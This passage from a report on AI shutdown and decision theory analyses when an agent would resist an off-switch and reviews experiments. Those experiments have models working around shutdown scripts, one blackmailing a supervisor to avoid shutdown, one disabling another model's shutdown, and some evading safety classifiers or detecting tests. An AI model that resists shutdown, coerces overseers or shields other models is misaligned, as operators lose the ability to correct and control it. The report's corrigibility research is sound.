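Making the commitment visible has similar limits. A commitment can't influence an agent that neither learns of it nor predicts it, so the operator needs some way to show it to the agent. That is enough for an agent that updates on what it sees, but an updateless agent can see the commitment and still refuse if refusing deters enough other operators from making one.

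A comment on Dai's post points out that any sane decision theory recommends swerving in a game of Chicken against a rock. Operators could try to imitate the rock by automating shutdown, so that a timer or sensor presses the button without a human decision. An updateless agent may still distinguish a rock that happened to be in the road from one that somebody put there to make the agent swerve. By that reasoning, a shutdown timer that the law required on every machine should work better than one that an operator fitted because she expected this agent to give in, since the legally required timer would be there whatever the agent's policy was.

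An operator can also decide whether to press without finding out what the agent has committed to, so that the agent's commitment can't make her hold back. The agent then refuses only if the probability of a press is below 1/12. One reader of Kokotajlo's post compared this to a driver who puts on a blindfold so that his opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is itself a commitment, made in the hope that the other side will notice it and adjust. The operator still needs the agent to know, or at least expect, that she isn't looking.

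*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally rested on a similar idea, that an agent can resist another agent's influence by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

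Not looking is a problem for developers, who need to examine an agent to find out whether it is safe. They can mostly solve this by examining it before deployment, when they can leave a refuser switched off. If being left off is worth 0 to the agent, and developers catch more than two thirds of refusers without wrongly rejecting compliant agents, complying is the better policy even for an agent certain that every operator would later hold back from pressing the button. What developers learn should affect whether they deploy the agent, but not whether they press the button once it is running.

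The operator's most dependable option is to remove the agent's ability to refuse. If a press cuts the power through a circuit the agent can't reach, refusing changes nothing, and the operator gets 3 whatever the agent's policy or decision theory. Unlike committing first or making the commitment visible, this relies on engineering rather than on how the agent responds to commitments. But it ensures shutdown only after a press, and the agent may still jam the button beforehand, as in the first worked example.

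The operator can gain something without making refusal impossible. She holds back from a refuser because fighting is worth −10 to her and holding back is worth 1. Suppose that backups and spare hardware raise the value of fighting to 2, while the agent still loses 10. She will now press regardless of what the agent has committed to, and an agent whose prior includes this puts s near zero and complies. This partial measure depends on the agent having an accurate prior, but it works on both CDT and updateless agents. If the agent refuses by mistake, the operator also does better by stopping it than by holding back.

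### Whether to let information affect the choice

Soto thinks commitment races come from a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can respond well to whatever they do, but they can exploit this by choosing what it has to respond to.

In the shutdown game with s still at 0.9, suppose the agent can find out in advance whether its operator is one who would hold back. If she doesn't notice it finding out, it can refuse when she would hold back and comply when she wouldn't, which is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If she does notice, she stands firm because she knows the agent will comply, and it gets 1. If v is the chance that she notices, finding out is worth 2.8 − 1.8v on average. Committing to refuse without finding out is worth 1.7, so the agent should find out only if v is below about 0.61.

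Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on all the information, others can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless after all. He concludes that an agent can't use a rule independent of its prior to decide when to let its actions depend on what it learns. In the example, the answer depended on v and s, which the agent has to estimate before investigating either.

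Agents with different priors may therefore clash. Suppose the operator is also updateless, and is 90 per cent confident that an agent facing a committed operator will comply. She estimates that committing to press is worth 1.7 to her, compared with 1 for holding back from a refuser. The agent makes the same calculation about her. Both commit, expecting 1.7, and both get −10. Neither has miscalculated, and neither will back down on discovering the other's commitment. Open-minded updatelessness would not help the agent here, because its prior already gave a 10 per cent chance to an operator who presses, so she is not a new possibility.

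In Soto's trade-off, an agent that responds to whatever the operator does is exposed to her influence, but the operator wants that exposure. An agent that updated on her press would shut down and get only 1, which is bad for the agent but counts as complying. In this game, an agent that updated on its own calculations would also comply once it worked out that she will press. Operators want an updateless agent when it must keep obeying after discovering that it has nothing more to gain, but not when the agent would benefit from being stubborn.

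### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent need not fear information, because what it learns can't harm it unless somebody punishes it for having learned. On his view, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that situation. Soto agreed and said his description of updateless agents as scared of learning was only a caricature. The agent must still use its prior to decide which of its actions will depend on which information, and it can decide badly.

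Yudkowsky's point removes the worry that an updateless agent facing shutdown would need to cover its sensors or avoid hearing from its operators, since it can hear an instruction without having to act on it. Likewise, the agent that committed to refusing with s at 0.9 fights with full information, knowing that the operator has pressed the button and that it will lose 10 by fighting.

In a second reply, Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he and another person have to divide 10 dollars, and the other person demands 6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky thinks 5 is fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than 5 dollars on average and would have done better to ask for 5. Making the demand earlier doesn't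 help, and the two still reach an agreement most of the time.

This could make a fight much rarer in the shutdown game, but it would also make the button less reliable. Suppose the agent thinks that the fair outcome is 2 each, where the operator holds back and the agent stays ready to comply. If she presses, it complies with probability c, chosen so that she gains nothing over holding back:

3c − 10(1 − c) ≤ 2, so c ≤ 12/13.

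The agent would defy about one press in thirteen. Both sides would lose 10 each time it did, and the operator would no longer have an incentive to press. If the agent instead regarded a press followed by compliance as fair, it would always comply. The reply therefore works for operators only if the agent's idea of fairness already includes their right to stop it.

Whether an agent that refuses to give in to threats has to resist the button depends on what counts as a threat. Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings in 1984. If I say I will do something unless you do as I ask, it is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse for you but not for me. The operator gains 1 by pressing the button on a compliant agent, so she isn't threatening it. Her commitment to press even if the agent will fight is a threat on this definition, but so is the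 agent's commitment to fight if she presses. A rule against giving in to threats therefore doesn't determine which of them should yield.

Soto raises a similar difficulty for Yudkowsky's approach as a whole. An opponent can adopt a different notion of fairness and punish anyone who departs from it, which gives others a reason to adopt that notion too. He sees no reason to expect most superintelligent systems to settle on the same notion, since each may have fixed its own early. He also doesn't think greater intelligence must solve the problem. Beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't get easier as an agent becomes more capable, because the copy improves too, and bargaining may be similar.

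In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky accepted that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural issue, and said he was describing properties that a solution would need. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and didn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory. He thought it plausible that agents would try to win races to commit first as cleverly as they could, or end up with a messy mixture of racing and cooperating.

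### Choosing a policy for both sides

A reader of Soto's essay suggested extending updatelessness from one agent to several. An agent would use an agreed method of resolving conflicts to score joint policies, which specify what each party does, instead of choosing its own policy and predicting everyone else's. If all the parties used the same method, they would have no reason to race to commit first.

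In the shutdown game, adding up the payoffs doesn't distinguish between the three peaceful outcomes, because each has a total of 4. The Nash bargaining solution, with a fight as the alternative to agreement, selects the outcome in which the operator holds back and the agent stays ready to comply, because the product of the two sides' gains over a fight is highest there. It is 12 × 12 = 144, compared with 13 × 11 = 143 in each of the other two.

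An updateless agent that had adopted this joint policy would keep to its part. The operator would be tempted to press, since this would raise her payoff from 2 to 3, and the agent might not trust her to resist. More importantly, an agreement under which she never presses is no use to her. She needs one that lets her press when she has a good reason and specifies who decides whether the reason is good. If the agent decides, it can refuse whenever it disagrees with her, while if she decides, the agent's part of the agreement is to comply.

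The two sides also have to agree on a method before they can use it, and Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war over this kind of disagreement. An operator who designs the agent can try to build in her preferred method before any race begins, an advantage those systems lacked. But if she can do that reliably, she can also build in compliance directly, for instance by making the agent rank compliant policies above all others. The joint approach would be more useful between agents with different designers, or for an agent that nobody had managed to make compliant but was still willing to bargain.

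## Trained language models and standing commitments

In theory, someone can specify how an agent chooses, but a large language model's way of making choices comes out of its training. Developers train the model to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding some of its behaviour, without ever writing a decision theory into it. A developer who wanted an updateless model could reward updateless choices, but the model might not generalise from them as intended.

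In one sense, every trained model already follows a policy, because its parameters stay fixed between rounds of training and determine how likely it is to give each response to each input. But training selected this policy using the developers' rewards, whereas an updateless agent works out its policy from its own prior. The trained policy may also amount to "think about the situation and do what seems best", which settles very little in advance. Fixed parameters therefore don't guarantee that a model will keep a commitment once it finds a reason to drop it.

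### What models say about Newcomb-like problems

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a study of how language models reason about Newcomb's problem in December 2024. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post that summarises their result, models with more general ability and a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to take one box. In June 2025, another writer gave the problem to the models of the time, and all of them took one box. The post's own test, on models from early 2026, had the same result.

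It also gave them the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. CDT and FDT recommend smoking. On a simple reading, EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. The models chose to smoke, which, together with their choice of one box, matches FDT. But many defenders of EDT say that it also recommends smoking in realistic versions of the problem, so these answers don't show which theory, if any, a model favours.

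Oesterheld also wrote most of DTBench, a Redwood Research benchmark with 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 of these have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent right. The best models can therefore almost always work out what follows in situations with predictors and near-copies.

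The other 130 questions are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, describes a nearly linear trend in which models that understand decision theory better agree more often with EDT. But Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Since EDT and FDT agree on almost all of the questions, the trend shows that models are moving away from CDT but doesn't show which theory they are moving towards.

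Whether a model is updateless matters more for shutdown. In the deployment example, an agent that follows EDT and updates on what it sees will ignore the button, because it already knows that its developers have deployed it. The same agent can still take one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where it can't see what the boxes contain. DTBench has only a few questions that separate updating from updateless theories, including Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. In a reply to the commentary, a member of the DTBench team classified 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and only two of them separated updating from updateless theories. The team tentatively plans to add more such questions and to measure updatelessness separately.

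Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an assistant checks a program and notices that it will train an AI agent to act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer but may reflect only its view of an assistant's duties.

Choosing a policy from a prior also requires the prior to be reasonably stable. Cooper and colleagues test this indirectly with a second benchmark, ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent with each other. For example, one instance of a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than another instance gives A. Even the best models fall well short of full consistency. In the earlier off-switch game, where the threshold was about 0.947, two instances of the same model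 with priors of 0.93 and 0.96 would commit to opposite policies.

All these results concern written answers to hypothetical questions. A model can recommend paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because its training data included essays that recommend it, and it can do so without having to give anything up. To learn what a model would do, researchers have to put it in a situation where it can act.

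### What models do when told they will be shut down

In a study summarised by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested how thirteen models respond to an imminent shutdown. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

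The researchers then told the models in advance to allow a shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that the model should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they said this instruction took priority over any other.

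Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a different figure for Grok 4, reporting that its resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompting. The researchers varied the instruction's wording and whether they put it in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a whole session. These variations may explain the difference.

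In a Google DeepMind follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command that would trigger its shutdown. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no advance warning. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when they told it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, and to 100 per cent when they also said that this instruction took precedence over all others and told it to keep running the command. They added the instruction to keep running the command because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown.

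Gemini still complied 100 per cent of the time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. All three models complied every time if the shutdown instruction came after they had finished the maths problems.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because they had been given two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs in their own setup. They also found signs that Gemini suspected a test. In the version with an advance warning, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply.

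Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the remaining shutdown resistance came from a single model. The experiments are weak evidence that models want to survive, but they do show that a capable model may work around a shutdown to finish its task. The agent in the first worked example jammed the button because of the same incentive.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that the models may have recognised that staying on would help them reach their goals, but given more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write a prompt against every harmful means to an end, and he expects training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the models needed only to reason about the task in front of them, and that the results neither establish nor rule out a more general drive to survive. The reader answered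 that this narrow reasoning was what worried him, since a model that thought harder would apply it to many more tasks. This danger doesn't require models to value survival for its own sake, so the evidence against a survival drive does little to address his concern.

### Why obeying an advance instruction is not choosing a policy

Obeying an advance instruction to allow shutdown does not show that a model is keeping a commitment, because the instruction is still in the text the model reads when the shutdown message arrives. A model that decides afresh at that moment will comply if it ranks the instruction above the maths problems, and so will an updateless model with the same ranking. Nothing in the experiment depends on a prediction of what the model will do, so by the earlier proof the two methods of choosing lead to the same act.

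The models' sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out policy selection, because a policy can prescribe different responses to different instructions. To tell an updateless agent from an updating one, researchers would need a case in which the two would act differently.

For example, researchers could give a model a task that shutdown would spoil, then ask it to shut down without saying whether the task or the request matters more. In half of the runs, they would truthfully tell the model that they had run it only because an earlier test predicted that it would stop when asked. In the other half, they would say that they had run it regardless of any prediction. An updateless model that cared only about the task should stop more often in the first half, while an updating model with the same goal should ignore the request in both. The experiment would still be flawed, because a model might take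 the mention of the earlier test as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

Compliance with a shutdown message also doesn't show that a model would leave its operators alone beforehand. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had yet told it to shut down, so this was a failure of non-interference rather than of shutdown compliance.

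A model may also interfere with another model's shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless their prompts stressed the importance of their goals, but the prompts in the newer experiments did not do this. Clearer instructions about a model's own task may therefore not be enough to stop it from protecting other models.

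### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Developers could instead change what they reward, so that accepting shutdown becomes the agent's best choice. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to do this for a wide range of goals. He calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown or a change of goal when the request comes through a channel the developers have approved.

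He starts with a variant of the off-switch game. In an illustration with invented numbers, finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, being stopped is worth 0, and unplugging the off-switch costs 1. The human will try to stop the agent if the switch still works. The agent also decides whether it would accept a request to stop or reject it at no cost. Its options are worth:

| | Reject requests | Accept requests |
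|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 0 |
| Unplug the switch | 9 | 9 |

The agent does best to leave the switch alone and ignore any request. If it had to accept requests, it would unplug the switch.

The transformation then changes the agent's reward in three steps. It makes the agent myopic, meaning that it cares only about its immediate reward, and sets that reward equal to the long-run value that the original goal would predict for the act. It then bases this prediction on the assumption that the agent rejects requests, whether or not it actually does. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting them. In symbols, the reward for taking act a in state s is

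Q(s, a, reject) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts requests, 0 if it rejects them),

where Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal and δ is the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, the options become:

| | Reject requests | Accept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now leaves the switch alone and accepts any shutdown request. It has no reason to give up anything to unplug the switch, because its reward is already calculated as if requests couldn't stop it. It also has no reason to provoke a request, since it gets the bonus whether or not one comes. As long as no request arrives, it pursues the original goal as well as before. Thornley's neutral agents, by contrast, can perform worse because they ignore how their actions affect their own survival.

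Hudson extends the method to agents that the original agent creates, and two gridworld experiments suggest that simple agents can learn the transformed goals. The method works less well when the agent loses nothing by interfering. If unplugging the switch had no downside, the agent would be indifferent between unplugging it and leaving it alone, so developers have to make sure that the agent loses something by disrupting proper channels. The method also doesn't ensure that people know when to ask for a shutdown, or that a shutdown is harmless.

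### How the transformation depends on CDT

Hudson's agent treats each choice as affecting only the reward that follows it. In a less technical account of the proposal, he assumes the agent follows CDT and says that readers who doubt training will produce such an agent should treat CDT as part of the design. Myopia might not restrain an updateless agent in the same way, because that agent could take into account how its policy affects rewards at other times.

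Suppose the agent acts at two steps, and an operator will ask it to stop at the second with probability 0.5. As in the first worked example, finishing the task is worth 10 and stopping early is worth 4. The reward at the first step depends on a predictor trained on earlier runs of the same model. The predictor gives 7 if the model's policy is to accept requests, since it stopped in half of those runs, and 10 if its policy is to reject them. Accepting a request at the second step earns a bonus of 0.1.

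A myopic CDT agent at the second step accepts the request, since it can no longer affect the first reward. An updateless agent that judges its policy from before both steps and counts both rewards rejects it, because a policy of rejecting gains 3 at the first step and loses only 0.1 at the second. The example is this report's own. It departs from Hudson's formula, which requires predictions to assume that the agent will later pursue its original goal, whatever it actually does. A predictor that followed the formula exactly would remove the incentive to reject, but one trained on the agent's past behavior might not.

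Hudson expects training to select against theories other than CDT by default, because it improves a policy while holding the rest of the world constant. If training doesn't do this, he suggests fine-tuning models on CDT behaviour or adding CDT to the written principles used in training, though he worries that this wouldn't be robust. But one could argue that reinforcement learning produces something closer to FDT, since it adjusts a single policy that the model then uses everywhere.

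Neither tendency should be strong in ordinary training tasks, because nothing in them responds to the model's policy and both kinds of agent earn the same rewards. Training could favour one kind over the other in tasks with predictors or copies of the model. The DTBench results don't support Hudson's expectation, since the models that understand decision theory best give the answers that depart furthest from CDT. But those answers may come from what the models have read rather than from how they choose when they act.

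Developers may therefore have to choose which kind of reasoning to train. If a model obeys because its developers predicted it would, it is giving weight to a prediction it can no longer affect. Training it to follow CDT would remove that reason to obey, but training it to be updateless could undermine the myopia that Hudson's method relies on.

Updateless reasoning could also give models a reason to protect each other. Suppose that two copies of a model can each block the other's shutdown, and that each loses 1 by blocking and gains 6 if the other blocks. A CDT model that cares only about its own operation won't block, because its choice doesn't affect what its copy does. An FDT model reasons as in the twins' dilemma, so both copies block and each ends up 5 better off. The experiments that Fortune describes don't show that models protected others for this reason, but an operator with many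 copies of one model would have to consider this possibility.

### A trained priority on accepting correction

Anthropic takes a more direct approach, training Claude Opus 5 to act on the values in a document called Claude's constitution, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. If this training works, the model accepts correction because that is one of its own priorities, without having to work out whether a policy of accepting it has the highest expected utility.

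If an agent complies with shutdown only because its decision theory recommends it, its compliance depends on circumstances such as how accurately developers predict its behavior and whether operators would back down from a fight. A model trained to put accepting correction above its other aims would comply regardless. Training would, in effect, have taught it to rank compliant policies first.

Deriving compliance also requires more from training, because the developer has to produce a model that reasons updatelessly, starts from a suitable prior and assigns suitable values to outcomes. A mistake in any of these could make resistance the best policy. A trained priority avoids this risk, but the model still has to learn what counts as undermining oversight, and it may learn a version that covers only the cases in its training. Thornley had the same worry about training agents not to manipulate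 the shutdown button.

Anthropic's results are encouraging but incomplete. Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution, and Anthropic found no evasion of oversight when it monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, not pursuing an independent goal. The rate is low, but a model that produced a hundred million completions could still make thousands of such attempts.

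Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal workings indicate that it represents these actions as transgressive even as it takes them. Its training had not made its priorities reliable enough to prevent this, although these actions were not refusals to shut down. Mythos 5 also often detects that it is being evaluated, so its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to situations it classifies as unmonitored.

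A model could combine a trained priority with updateless reasoning. If it ranked policies by that priority from the start, updatelessness might stop it from abandoning the priority when someone in a long conversation argued persuasively for resisting shutdown. But it would keep a misunderstood priority just as firmly. For instance, a model trained to accept correction only from its original developers might keep refusing a regulator's instruction to shut down after learning that the regulator had legitimate authority over it.
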